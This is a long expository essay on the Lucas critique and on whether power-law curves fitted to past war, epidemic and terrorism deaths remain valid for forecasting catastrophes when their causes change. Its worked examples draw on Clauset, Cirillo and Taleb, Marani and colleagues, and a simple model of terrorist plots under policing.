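# The Lucas critique and forecasting catastrophes when their causes change

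## What did Lucas argue, and what makes a relationship invariant?

The Lucas critique is the argument that a relationship estimated from data under one policy may not hold under another, because the data reflect people's decisions, and people decide differently once the policy changes. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about models of inflation, consumption and investment. The same concern applies to any extrapolation from a historical record. Catastrophes are a hard case because the record contains few large events and nobody can run experiments to add more. Researchers have fitted probability curves to the deaths in past wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics to estimate how likely a much larger disaster is. The practical question is whether forecasters can keep using such a curve after the causes of the deaths have changed, for example because police have become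 better at foiling plots or AI has made a weapon easier to build.

### Some vocabulary for tails

A curve of this sort gives the *exceedance probability*, which is the chance that an event, once it has occurred, kills at least x people. The usual notation is Pr(X ≥ x). In a heavy-tailed curve this probability falls slowly as x grows, roughly as a power of x:

Pr(X ≥ x) = (x / x₀)^(−β), for x at or above x₀

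Here x₀ is the smallest event the analyst counts, and β is the *tail exponent*. With β = 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. If the analyst counts only events with at least 1,000 deaths, then one event in ten kills 10,000 or more, one in a hundred kills 100,000 or more, and one in a thousand kills a million or more. A smaller β means a heavier tail: with β = 0.5, about one event in 32 reaches a million deaths. (Some papers report the exponent α of the probability density instead. The conversion is α = β + 1, so an α of 2 and a β of 1 describe the same curve.)

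The exceedance probability applies only once an event has happened, so a forecast also needs the *event rate*, the expected number of events a year above a stated size. Suppose two events a year pass the 1,000-death threshold. An event that kills a million or more then happens about once every 500 years if β = 1, and about once every 16 years if β = 0.5. A small error in estimating the exponent, or a small change in the exponent itself, therefore affects the forecast a good deal.

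A forecaster who multiplies these two quantities and applies the answer to the next century assumes the process is *stationary*, meaning that neither the event rate nor the distribution of sizes changes over time. A stationary process can still produce sixty quiet years and then a world war, as long as the odds stay the same throughout.

A *fitted tail model* is a curve estimated only from the sizes of past events, with no account of what produced them. A *generative model* instead derives event sizes from a stated mechanism, such as police foiling plots or infections passing from person to person. Lucas drew much the same contrast in economics.

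### The argument of 1976

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took aim at the large statistical models that economists were using to compare policies. He wrote their common form as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

The state of the economy next period, y(t+1), is a function F of its current state y(t), policy and other outside influences x, random shocks ε, and parameters θ that economists estimate from past data. To judge a new policy, the analyst keeps F and θ fixed, changes the path of x, and computes the resulting path of y.

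Lucas objected to keeping θ when policy changes. The equations inside F describe what households and firms do, such as how much they spend at a given income or how much equipment they buy at a given tax rate, and these choices depend on what they expect. A household that gets a pay rise will spend more of it if it thinks the rise will last, so a coefficient that links spending to income already reflects beliefs about future income. If a government changes its policy in a way that people notice, those beliefs change and the coefficient changes too. An analyst who still uses the old coefficient is simulating the economy as it was before the policy changed. Lucas put the argument as a syllogism, concluding that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

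The classic case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists concluded from the curve that a government could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls this inference a fallacy, because the fitted line was never a structural trade-off that policy could exploit. A simplified version of Lucas's model shows where the inference goes wrong. Like the original, it uses output rather than unemployment, but the letters are changed.

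Suppliers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether customers want more of the product, which is a reason to make more of it, or whether all prices are rising, which is no reason at all. They compromise, and raise output in proportion to the amount by which inflation exceeds what they expected:

output = y* + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

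Here y* is normal output and s measures how strongly suppliers react. If inflation has averaged π for many years, people expect π, and the equation becomes

output = (y* − sπ) + s × inflation

An economist who fits a straight line to those years finds a slope of s and an intercept of y* − sπ. The intercept depends on expected inflation, but the economist can't see this in the data because expected inflation hasn't varied. Suppose y* = 100, s = 0.5 and π = 2. The fitted line is then output = 99 + 0.5 × inflation, and a government that raises inflation to 6 expects output of 102. It may get that for a while, but once people come to expect inflation of 6, the intercept falls to 97 and output returns to 100, with inflation four points higher than before.

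The slope is no safer than the intercept. In Lucas's model

s = γ × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where γ is the willingness of suppliers to shift production between periods, τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If policy makes inflation more erratic, σ² rises. A higher price then carries less news about demand for any one product, and suppliers react less to it. With γ = 1 and the two variances equal, s is 0.5; triple σ² and it drops to 0.25.

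The slope and the intercept are *reduced-form parameters*, which means that an analyst can fit them directly, but they are functions of other quantities and change when those do. γ is a candidate for a *structural parameter*, one that is supposed to stay the same under the change in question. Lucas thought it would be reasonably stable because it reflects things like how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later. This is a judgement about the world and does not follow from the algebra.

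A more elaborate regression doesn't fix the problem either. Suppose that inflation is persistent, so that a fraction ρ of this year's inflation carries over into next year's. A regression that includes last year's inflation will then fit well, but its coefficients will sum to a "long-run" trade-off of s(1 − ρ), which is not zero, even though the true long-run trade-off in the model is. Economists had been running this sort of simulation to test whether permanently higher inflation permanently raises employment, and Lucas concluded that their tests were irrelevant to that question.

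Another of Lucas's examples gives a rough idea of how large the error can be. Governments sometimes offer firms a tax credit for buying equipment, and the best estimates of its effect at the time assumed that firms treat any tax change as permanent. But firms have a strong reason to buy now if they expect the credit to disappear. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that a credit which governments offer often but always withdraw quickly would raise the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size, solely because firms' expectations differ. On a more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These are order-of-magnitude figures from a very simple model, and he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the second.

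### Good forecasts from the wrong structure

Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasting record was good and likely to improve. His explanation, which also bears on catastrophe curves, was that working forecasters were in effect tracking a θ that drifted. They re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had erred in one direction for several quarters, they adjusted its intercept to compensate. They also made little use of data from before 1947, although if the structure were fixed, more data could only sharpen the estimates, especially data from extreme years like those of the Depression. Tracking θ this way can give accurate forecasts one quarter ahead, but uncertainty grows without limit as the forecasts extend further into the future.

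So a good record under the old policy is no evidence about the new one. Likewise, a tail curve may pass every test of fit on two centuries of wars, but those tests compare the curve with deaths that the old causes produced. Analysts of catastrophes also have less room to adapt than economic forecasters had. Large events are rare, so estimating β requires the longest record available, including the kind of distant data that Lucas's forecasters preferred to leave out. Analysts also lack a series of quarterly errors they could use to correct their forecasts.

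A case closer to security is Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed it. An analyst who compared robberies with spending on guards would find no relationship, since the number of robberies is zero whatever the spending, and might recommend dismissing the guards. The mistake is easy to see once the event rate is split in two:

robberies a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

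Both factors depend on the guards. Thieves stay away because they expect to fail, and they would reconsider if the guards left. The record of zero robberies comes from years when the guards were there, so it contains almost no information about what would happen without them. The same reasoning applies to any disaster missing from the record, since precautions that somebody now proposes to relax may have prevented it.

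Lucas's own remedy was to model how θ depends on policy. He let a parameter λ describe the policy rule and replaced the fixed θ with a function θ(λ), which the analyst has to estimate. A change of rule then alters both the path of the policy variables and how people behave in response. Estimating θ(λ) is harder than fitting a line, but Lucas thought it feasible for a rule that people know and understand.

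If policy changes through a series of unannounced decisions, people learn of it slowly and unevenly, and Lucas accepted that their responses would be unpredictable. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what rule firms believed they faced even under the 1962 investment tax credit, because the policy was so new. Few of the changes that affect the risk of mass death will come as well-explained rules.

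Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's critique also applies to his own strategy. If people form sensible expectations about policy, they should have given some weight to a change of rule before it happened, and their old behaviour should reflect that. An analyst who treats the new rule as a complete surprise that will then last for ever is attributing to people a belief that the theory says they would not hold. Grossman's response was to model the policymakers' choices as well, and to separate forecasts (what will happen) from counterfactuals (what would happen under a policy nobody is going to choose). The objection seems right to me as a point of logic, but it doesn't make the fitted line any more reliable.

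### Autonomy, from Frisch to Haavelmo

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, traces the key concepts to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch around 1930. Frisch thought of an economy as a set of relations that all hold at once, and he saw that this makes it hard to recover any one of them by fitting curves to data. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer (2011), in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*, describe his geometrical version of the point. Suppose three variables obey two linear relations. Each relation is a plane, so the observations cluster along the line where the planes cross. Infinitely many planes pass through that line, so we cannot tell from the data which two are the actual relations. A computer will still return a best-fitting plane, but only because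 of random noise in the measurements.

In 1938 Frisch applied this to the work of the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had fitted a system of equations to the business cycle for the League of Nations. Hendry and Morgan (1995) first published Frisch's memorandum, as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch called Tinbergen's work perhaps the most important advance in its field for years. But he denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle, because Tinbergen had more or less assumed that the relations he got by fitting curves were of the same nature as those in the theory.

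Frisch's student and assistant Trygve Haavelmo gave the idea its best-known form in a 1944 monograph. He imagined driving a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a given speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, because it depends on many other relations continuing to hold. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy with respect to the car, because they still describe one part of the mechanism when other parts change.

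Haavelmo also defined one relation as more autonomous than another if it is true in a larger share of the structures the economy might conceivably have. A relation derived by combining several others, which he called *confluent*, can therefore never be more autonomous than the relations it combines, because it needs all of them to hold.

One of his examples, from 32 years before Lucas's critique, involves the kind of policy change Lucas described. Suppose that prices rise whenever banks lend more than people save, and that banks respond to this excess lending by raising interest rates. While they do this, rising prices and rising interest rates go together, and a fitted curve will show a positive relationship between them. If the banks instead simply set a high rate, borrowing falls and prices rise more slowly. A forecast based on the fitted curve would have given the effect of the new policy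 the wrong sign.

Haavelmo made two further distinctions that matter more for catastrophes than they did for interest rates. First, he distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation may hold for a century because it is robust or because nothing happened that would have broken it, and the observations look the same in both cases. Second, he distinguished a factor's *potential* influence from its *factual* influence in a given body of data. A factor that could have an enormous effect will show none if it never varied during the period the data cover. An analyst then drops it from the model as irrelevant and has no explanation for what happens when it changes.

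People ordinarily find out what changing a factor would do by running experiments. Haavelmo was concerned with people who can't run them. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, describe the analogy with controlled experiments as the linchpin of his method for passive observation. People who study war and pandemics are passive observers in this sense, because they have to rely on the variation in the historical record.

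### Invariant to what?

A relationship, then, is invariant only to particular changes. The throttle curve still holds when the driver changes, but not on a steep hill. The chemistry of burning petrol still applies on the hill, but it can't be used to predict the speed of an electric car. Haavelmo accepted that any system of relations might turn out to rest on a deeper one. Statistical tests on the existing data cannot complete the search for autonomous relations, which he described as an art that draws on factual knowledge.

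Later work on causation keeps the same condition. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, write that a causal model carries over to new settings as long as the causal mechanisms stay intact. They also show that two models can agree exactly about everything observed and still predict different effects of an intervention. A model is therefore not safe just because it is causal or generative. Such a model does specify which mechanisms must stay fixed, so a critic can ask whether they will.

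The part of a relationship that carries over to a new regime may also be less visible than the fitted curve. A comment in the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes one probability law for the past and a different one for the future under a new economic regime, where the link between them may be a single parameter that appears in both. The average outcome for given conditions, which a regression estimates, can change even if that parameter stays the same. For tails, this means that β might change while some quantity underlying it does not.

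### Responses, parameter shifts and new pathways

Invariance is relative to a class of changes, so we will name three classes. The split used for Fort Knox shows how they differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 groups a year attempt an attack large enough to kill 1,000 people, and that one attempt in 20 succeeds. The result is two events a year, as in the earlier example.

A *response* is a change in people's behaviour caused by a policy, a threat or a forecast. If a government cuts the number of guards and the number of groups that try rises from 40 to 60, the extra 20 are a response. People also respond when they stay indoors during an epidemic because they are afraid. A published forecast causes a response if it persuades a government to spend money on prevention.

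A *parameter shift* is a change in the strength of an existing mechanism. If better equipment doubles the success rate to one in ten, the 40 attempts produce four events a year instead of two, without anyone changing their mind. In this simple case β does not change, but other shifts could change it, depending on the mechanism.

A *new pathway* is a causal route to mass death that contributed nothing to the historical record. It adds a term to the forecast:

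total rate = rate through old routes + rate through the new route

With β = 1, the old routes produce events that kill a million or more people at a rate of 0.002 a year. If a new route produces such events at 0.01 a year, the total is 0.012, six times the old figure. The fitted curve can be correct about the old routes and still miss most of the risk. The new route is an example of Haavelmo's factor with a large potential influence and a factual influence of zero.

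Lucas's argument is about the responses of people who form expectations and act on them, so it doesn't apply to a virus that spreads faster because more people travel. He knew that parameters also move for other reasons. In a footnote, he mentioned that technological change shifts what firms can produce, and suggested that a random walk probably describes this drift well. The older idea of autonomy covers responses, parameter shifts and new pathways, because Haavelmo defined it by whether a relation still holds after the structure changes, regardless of who or what changed it.

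The difference affects what a critic of a fitted tail has to show. A critic who says the curve will fail because terrorists will adapt to a new form of surveillance is making Lucas's argument, and has to give some account of what the terrorists want and know. If the critic's reason is that a new tool makes attacks deadlier, the claim is about a parameter shift, and the critic has to measure the tool's effect. Someone who claims a new pathway has to argue that the route exists at all, which past death tolls cannot show. A single invention may well have all three effects. Cheap drones could make existing kinds of attack more likely to succeed, draw in groups that would not otherwise have tried, and let attackers reach a target that no one could attack before. An analyst correcting the old curve would have to estimate each effect separately, and would find evidence for some much sooner than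 for others.

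## What do fitted tails of war and epidemic deaths assume, and why have they seemed stable?

Curves fitted to past wars have held up surprisingly well without correction. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English pioneer of weather forecasting, collected figures on the wars of 1820 to 1945 and proposed that new wars break out at random with the same chance every year, which statisticians call a *Poisson process*, and that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Both rules are stationary, meaning that they stay the same over time, and neither involves alliances, weapons or ideology.

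### Two centuries of interstate wars

The American computer scientist Aaron Clauset made the modern version of Richardson's claim. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he asked whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945 reflects a real change in what produces wars, or whether a stable but highly variable process would produce such a lull anyway. He presented the analysis again in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

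Clauset used the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, as listed in the Correlates of War project's standard academic dataset. For the tail, the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated a density exponent α of 1.53 ± 0.07, so β is 0.53. A new war of any size began every 1.91 years on average. He could not distinguish the sizes of the 51 wars from independent draws from a power law, or the gaps between all 95 wars from those of a Poisson process.

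A β of 0.53 makes for a very heavy tail, in which a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. We can use it to work out by hand how likely another war as deadly as the Second World War is, counting its 16.6 million battle deaths and leaving out civilians. The record has 51 tail wars in 181 years, or 0.28 a year. The chance that one of them grows this large is

Pr(X ≥ 16.6 million) = (16,600,000 / 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.0163

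and multiplying by the rate gives 0.28 × 0.0163 ≈ 0.0046 such wars a year. Over a century the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37 per cent. Clauset, who resampled the historical record many times instead of relying on one curve, got 43 per cent.

A cruder estimate doesn't use a curve. One war in 95 was this deadly, and there are about 52 wars in a century, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42 per cent. The three figures are close, but they aren't independent, because they all depend on the same few enormous wars. Changing β by its margin of 0.07 in either direction changes the hand-calculated answer to 23 or 55 per cent.

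The fit assumes that both the rate and the exponent are constant over time. The rate of 0.28 is an average over 181 years, and the exponent comes from pooling wars fought with muskets and wars fought with jet aircraft.

### The long peace as a test

The end of the Second World War is the obvious place to look for a change in the rate of large wars. The period since 1940 looks unusual compared with the generation before it, but much less so compared with the nineteenth century. Clauset counted the wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of the record. Nineteen began before 1940 and five between 1940 and 2003, so the rate fell from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.8. But ten of the nineteen began between 1914 and 1939. The other nine began in the 91 years before that, about one a decade.

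To test how surprising such a lull would be, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping the dates of the 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long as the lull with no more than five large wars, and 11 per cent contained a burst as violent as 1914–1939. When he extended the simulation beyond 2003, with large wars still arriving every 12.8 years, the lull took about another hundred years to stand out from chance by the usual standard. With no further large wars at all, it took only a few decades less.

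The 62 per cent figure is for a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who had picked out 1940 in advance would need the probability for the period starting then. The average rate over the whole record implies about 8.5 large wars in those 64 years, and a Poisson process with that mean produces five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. This is more suggestive, but it still falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

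These tests can miss changes that would matter a great deal to a forecaster. Clauset says his analysis can rule out only a dramatic change after 1945. The exponent could also have changed undetected. With n wars in the tail, the standard error of β is roughly β/√n, which for 51 wars gives the reported 0.07. Suppose an analyst splits the 51 wars into two equal groups, and the true β was 0.53 in the earlier group and 0.80 in the later. The two estimates would typically differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Yet the chance that a tail war reaches the size of the Second World War would have fallen by a factor of eight.

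### Why would the record look stationary at all?

Even so, the fit is odd, because the absolute number and sizes of wars since 1823 look as if they came from one unchanging process, while the world's population, the number of states, commerce, public health, communications and the ways of fighting have all changed enormously. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery" and suggests two possible explanations.

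Fitted tails of war deaths may have seemed stable because several trends offset each other. Many measures of violence have declined, but others, such as the frequency of military disputes and terrorist attacks, seem to have risen, and these opposing trends could hide a real change in what causes wars. The tails may also have seemed stable because wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while the European powers settled into peace after 1945. The global total may have stayed level by coincidence, or because the same developments that calmed Europe helped cause wars elsewhere.

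In a passage of his 2018 paper quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), Clauset wrote that people's decisions matter a great deal for particular wars, but that the distributed nature of the international system dampens the effect of any individual or coalition on the long-run statistics.

Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal to a forecaster. If the curve is level because trends or regions happen to cancel out, it is confluent in Haavelmo's sense and will fail when they stop cancelling. If it is level because no single actor can shift it, it is largely autonomous with respect to any one government's policy. That would partly answer Lucas's critique, but the answer would be weaker for a technology that reaches every government at about the same time.

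Pooling can also make the timing of wars look steadier than it is. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) collected 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts within pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, counting disputes that stopped short of war. The gaps follow a power law between about 250 and 20,000 days, so the chance of a new clash falls the longer a pair has been at peace, rather than staying constant. But adding together many roughly independent pairs produces a total that looks close to a Poisson process. A steady worldwide rate is therefore poor evidence that the processes behind it are unchanging.

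### A longer record, with a ceiling

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked further back for more data. They assembled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting civilians as well as soldiers and including some mass killings by dictatorships. They measured tail weight with the *shape parameter* ξ, which is 1/β. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.50, so β is 0.67. For conflicts since 1500 alone, ξ is 1.41 and β is 0.71.

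Many of the tolls are uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore redrew each toll at random from the range historians give, and in other runs resampled the conflicts or deleted up to a tenth of the large ones. The estimate of ξ hardly changed, and it stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of the resampled datasets.

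A ξ above 1 has an awkward consequence, which is that the average size of a war is mathematically infinite. In practice this means that the average of past wars never settles down, because the next one may outweigh all the others together. The true average must be finite, since a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handled this by stretching the scale of deaths so that the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion, sits at infinity:

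φ(y) = L − H log( (H − y) / (H − L) )

Here y is the toll, L the smallest toll counted and H the ceiling. The stretching barely changes the toll of any real war (73 million deaths become 73.4 million), but 3.6 billion deaths become about 5 billion. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale, converted it back, and computed what they call the *shadow mean*, the average of the fitted curve with the ceiling applied. With past tolls scaled up to the 2015 population and a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 37 million, compared with an average of 18 million in the sample. Averaging past wars would therefore underestimate the expected toll by about half.

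The correction depends on a part of the curve with no observations. Of the conflicts in the list, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms in the third century killed the largest share of humanity, 19 per cent. Between 19 and 100 per cent, the curve's shape comes from the choice of formula and the ceiling.

Cirillo and Taleb agree with Richardson about timing. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years, so we can learn very little from several decades without one. They could not reject a constant rate of large conflicts since 1500. They also say they do not assume a single process behind all conflicts, since wars in different centuries and continents had different origins. Fitting one curve to all these wars therefore needs some other justification.

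### What extreme value theory guarantees

The usual answer is a theorem from the 1970s named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Take a random quantity X, such as the size of a war, choose a high threshold u, and look only at how far X exceeds u. For a large class of distributions, as u rises, the excess approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

Pr(X − u > w, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

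σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive and w is large, this is a power law with β = 1/ξ. The result resembles the better-known theorem that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, whatever the quantities are. It tells an analyst which family of curves to try, even if the analyst doesn't know how wars start or spread. The result is the best theoretical argument for fitted tails, and it explains why the same formula turns up for wars, floods and epidemics.

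The theorem gives the form of the tail for draws from one distribution, in the limit of high thresholds. The analyst still has to estimate ξ from data and decide how high the threshold must be. Cirillo and Taleb chose 25,000 deaths with the help of diagnostic plots. They also checked whether record-sized wars had occurred about as often as they would in independent draws from one distribution. Their data look consistent with this, but 565 such draws should produce only about seven records, so the check is weak.

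An invented example shows how the threshold can mislead. Suppose that 99 in 100 events above 1,000 deaths come from a process with β = 1 and the other 1 in 100 from a process with β = 0.5. The rarer process has a heavier tail, so it produces most of the events above about 10 million deaths. But hardly any events are that large, so someone with a few hundred observations would probably fit a β close to 1 and find that the curve passes every test. That curve would understate the probability of an event exceeding a billion deaths by a factor of eleven. The theorem still holds for this mixture, whose tail exponent is 0.5, but that exponent can be seen only at thresholds far above anything in the data.

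Suppose that the heavy-tailed process starts next year. The theorem applies to both the old distribution and the new mixture, but with different values of ξ, and it doesn't establish how the two values are related. An exponent estimated from past wars is thus a reduced-form parameter in the sense of the Lucas critique. The theorem justifies the curve's shape, but it doesn't ensure that the exponent will stay the same when the process changes. Cirillo himself, in his section on war for the review *Forecasting* (2020), recommends extreme value theory for cautious forecasts, but "with many caveats".

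### Epidemics: a fixed shape and a moving rate

For epidemics, researchers have already abandoned half of the stationary model. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have a known death toll and duration. They analysed *intensity*, which is deaths per year of the epidemic as a share of world population. A generalized Pareto curve with ξ = 1.40 fits the intensities over nearly four orders of magnitude. The tail exponent they report, 0.71, is 1/ξ and describes the exceedance probability, so it is a β and needs no conversion. However, an epidemic that kills ten million people in one year has five times the intensity of one that kills as many over five years, so the exponent for total deaths could be different.

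The number of epidemics a year varied ninefold over the period, with clear runs of busy and quiet decades, so Marani and colleagues did not assume a constant rate. They used one curve for intensity throughout and combined it with the number of epidemics recorded in each twenty-year window. Their parameters imply that about one epidemic in 285 reaches the intensity of the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5.7 people per thousand a year. They put the average wait for such an event at 91 years around 1918, which corresponds to about three new epidemics a year. At the 2000–2019 rate of about 0.7 a year, the wait is 400 years. A standard stationary analysis of the same data gives 235 years for the whole period, which overstates the wait around 1918 and understates it today.

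If new diseases emerged three times as often, as some evidence on environmental change suggests they might, the wait would fall from 400 years to 127. Marani and colleagues can make this forecast because they let the rate of outbreaks change while keeping the curve for intensity fixed. Their method is halfway between a fitted tail and a generative model, since the rate can respond to a change in the world, but they estimate it from counts and do not model what drives it. The method works only if the change makes outbreaks more frequent without also making each one deadlier or harder to stop, either of which may change ξ or σ.

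They hold the curve fixed because very different diseases, over three and a half centuries, all seem to fall on it. This is real evidence, but it covers only the epidemics they selected. They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and they left out everything after 1945 because they often couldn't tell how later epidemics had ended. So they fitted the curve to epidemics that medicine had not stopped, and then used it for the twenty-first century. Some of the ninefold variation may also come from changes in how well people recorded epidemics, mainly in the early part of the period.

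Covid-19 shows how much human behaviour can change an epidemic's place on the curve. It killed about 2.5 million people a year, an intensity of 0.33 per thousand, and the curve implies an event of this intensity every 59 years. But lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine kept deaths down. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. At eight times the intensity, the implied interval is 209 years. Lucas's critique applies directly, since the curve comes from centuries in which people had fewer ways to respond.

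### Has the war record really been stable?

Researchers dispute the evidence that wars follow a stationary process. The economist Michael Spagat and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that nobody should conclude there was no change after 1945 without directly comparing the periods before and after. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) instead searched for breaks without choosing a date in advance. They first tested the available methods on artificial power-law data with known breaks and found that most reported far too many. They settled on two procedures and put most trust in the breaks that both detected.

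This method finds a break just before the First World War and another just after the Second when applied to all types of war in the Correlates of War data. Other possible breaks, in the 1830s or around 1840 and in 1994, depend more on the dataset and on whether the analyst divides deaths by world population. The method finds no break in wars between non-state groups. The main result pools interstate, civil and other wars, so a change in the mix could produce a break even if no single type of war had changed. But the dates agree with the count of large wars given earlier, in which 1914–1939 is the unusual period. If these breaks are real, a single curve for two centuries averages over at least two regimes, and the forecaster also needs to estimate the chance of returning to the violent one.

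In 2020, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård found a break in the very same 95 wars that Clauset had used. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out their model, which in slightly different letters is

Pr(X ≤ x) = [ v / (1 + v) ]^a, where v = ((x − 1,000) / m)^θ

They allowed all three parameters to change after the break. The most likely date was 1950, the year the Korean War began, though 1939 and 1965 were also plausible. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clauset, because the model covers all 95 wars, including the 44 below his threshold. For large x the exceedance probability is approximately a(m/x)^θ, so θ is the tail exponent, like β, while a and m affect both ordinary wars and the level of the tail. If typical wars became smaller while θ stayed the same, the model would show a break even though the tail exponent had not changed. *Decline of war or end of positive check?*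 (2020) puts the most likely break at 1947, but the estimated probability of a change never exceeds 0.37, and the raw battle deaths show no noticeable decline in severity.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still use an α of 1.53 above 7,061 deaths, from data that end in 2003, so their paper is not a new test of the exponent. They propose that the tail is heavy because fighting in an interstate war is about as likely to intensify as to subside from one year to the next, however large the war already is. Very large civil wars tend to wind down instead. The sizes of civil wars do not follow the interstate curve, so the tail depends on the kind of war even within the same decades.

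### The argument from past stability

There is still a good case for trusting the fitted curves. Since 1823 states have adopted railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons for war, yet the curve for interstate wars has been stable enough that specialists still disagree about whether it has changed. Richardson's density exponent for deadly quarrels with more than 1,000 dead was about 1.5, as Fagan and colleagues report, and Clauset got 1.53 with nearly sixty more years of wars. Researchers have claimed similar stability for terrorism. A critic who wants to discard the curve because of a new invention should explain why that invention differs from all the earlier ones.

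I think this argument deserves some weight, but less than it first appears to. Clauset's data contain most of the wars that Richardson used, so the agreement between their exponents is only partly a new test. Clauset also chose a period for which Richardson's model was plausible, starting after the shift in the severity of war that followed the French Revolution. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics whose outcome medicine had changed. Some of the apparent stability therefore comes from which data the researchers chose.

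The argument is strongest for changes like those in the record, in which new weapons and institutions spread over decades and states had time to adjust to each other. Such parameter shifts and responses have occurred many times since 1823, and their effects on the curve were too small or too well offset to detect with confidence. The record is less reassuring about a new pathway. Nuclear weapons are close to an example. Several states have had them for decades, but no two have ever fought a nuclear war, so we know the curve has held while the weapons existed, but not whether it would hold if they were used on a large scale.

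## What do generative models of conflict say the tail depends on?

A generative model makes the exponent β a function of other quantities, such as how quickly police catch people planning an attack. A forecaster can then ask which changes would not affect β. Researchers have proposed two models of this kind for terrorism, and the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman has built one for wars between states. The two models of terrorism produce almost the same curve but predict completely different effects of policing on it.

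### Planning against interdiction

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed 10,878 attacks that injured or killed at least one person between 1968 and mid-2006. For the 547 attacks that killed 12 or more, they estimated a density exponent α of 2.38 ± 0.06, so β is about 1.4. The tail is much thinner than that for interstate wars, where β is 0.53.

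To explain the curve, they adapted a model by Reed and Hughes in which a quantity grows exponentially until a random event stops it. In their version, the quantity is the number of people a plot could kill. Planners can do more damage if they have longer to prepare, but each extra month is also another chance for the police to arrest them or for them to lose heart.

The derivation takes a few lines. A plot that could kill x₀ people at the start can kill

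x = x₀ e^(μt)

after planning time t, where μ is the rate at which severity grows. Police foil plots, or planners abandon them, at a constant rate ν, so a plot survives to time t with probability e^(−νt). Suppose also that planners aim for long and short plots equally often, so that long-planned attacks are rare only because few plots last that long. An attack kills at least x people if its planning lasted at least ln(x/x₀)/μ. Therefore

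Pr(X ≥ x) = e^(−ν ln(x/x₀)/μ) = (x/x₀)^(−ν/μ)

which is a power law with β = ν/μ. (The preprint has an equivalent formula but swaps the verbal descriptions of the two rates. On a literal reading, the tail would get thinner when planning pays off faster.)

With β = 1.4, about 38 per cent of plots survive the time it takes their severity to double. To reach 1,000 times the threshold, a plot's severity must double about ten times, which has a probability of 1,000^(−1.4), or 0.0063 per cent. If a new tool doubles μ and nothing else changes, β falls to 0.7 and the probability rises about 126-fold, to 0.8 per cent. If the police then double ν as well, β returns to 1.4 and the probability falls back to 0.0063 per cent.

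The 547 attacks in 38.5 years average about 14 a year, so the model gives an attack with 12,000 deaths roughly once in 1,100 years at β = 1.4 and once in nine years at β = 0.7. This may understate the increase. If plots begin with the potential to kill one person, doubling μ also multiplies the number that ever reach 12 deaths by 5.7, and attacks with 12,000 deaths become about 700 times as frequent. Clauset and his co-authors expect the weapon, the target or the planners' resources to limit growth at some point, which is a reason not to extend the curve indefinitely.

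On this account, the fitted exponent for terrorism is a reduced-form parameter that depends on policing through ν and on access to weapons and expertise through μ. The number of plots people start affects only the event rate, and a change that raises ν and μ in the same proportion leaves the exponent unchanged.

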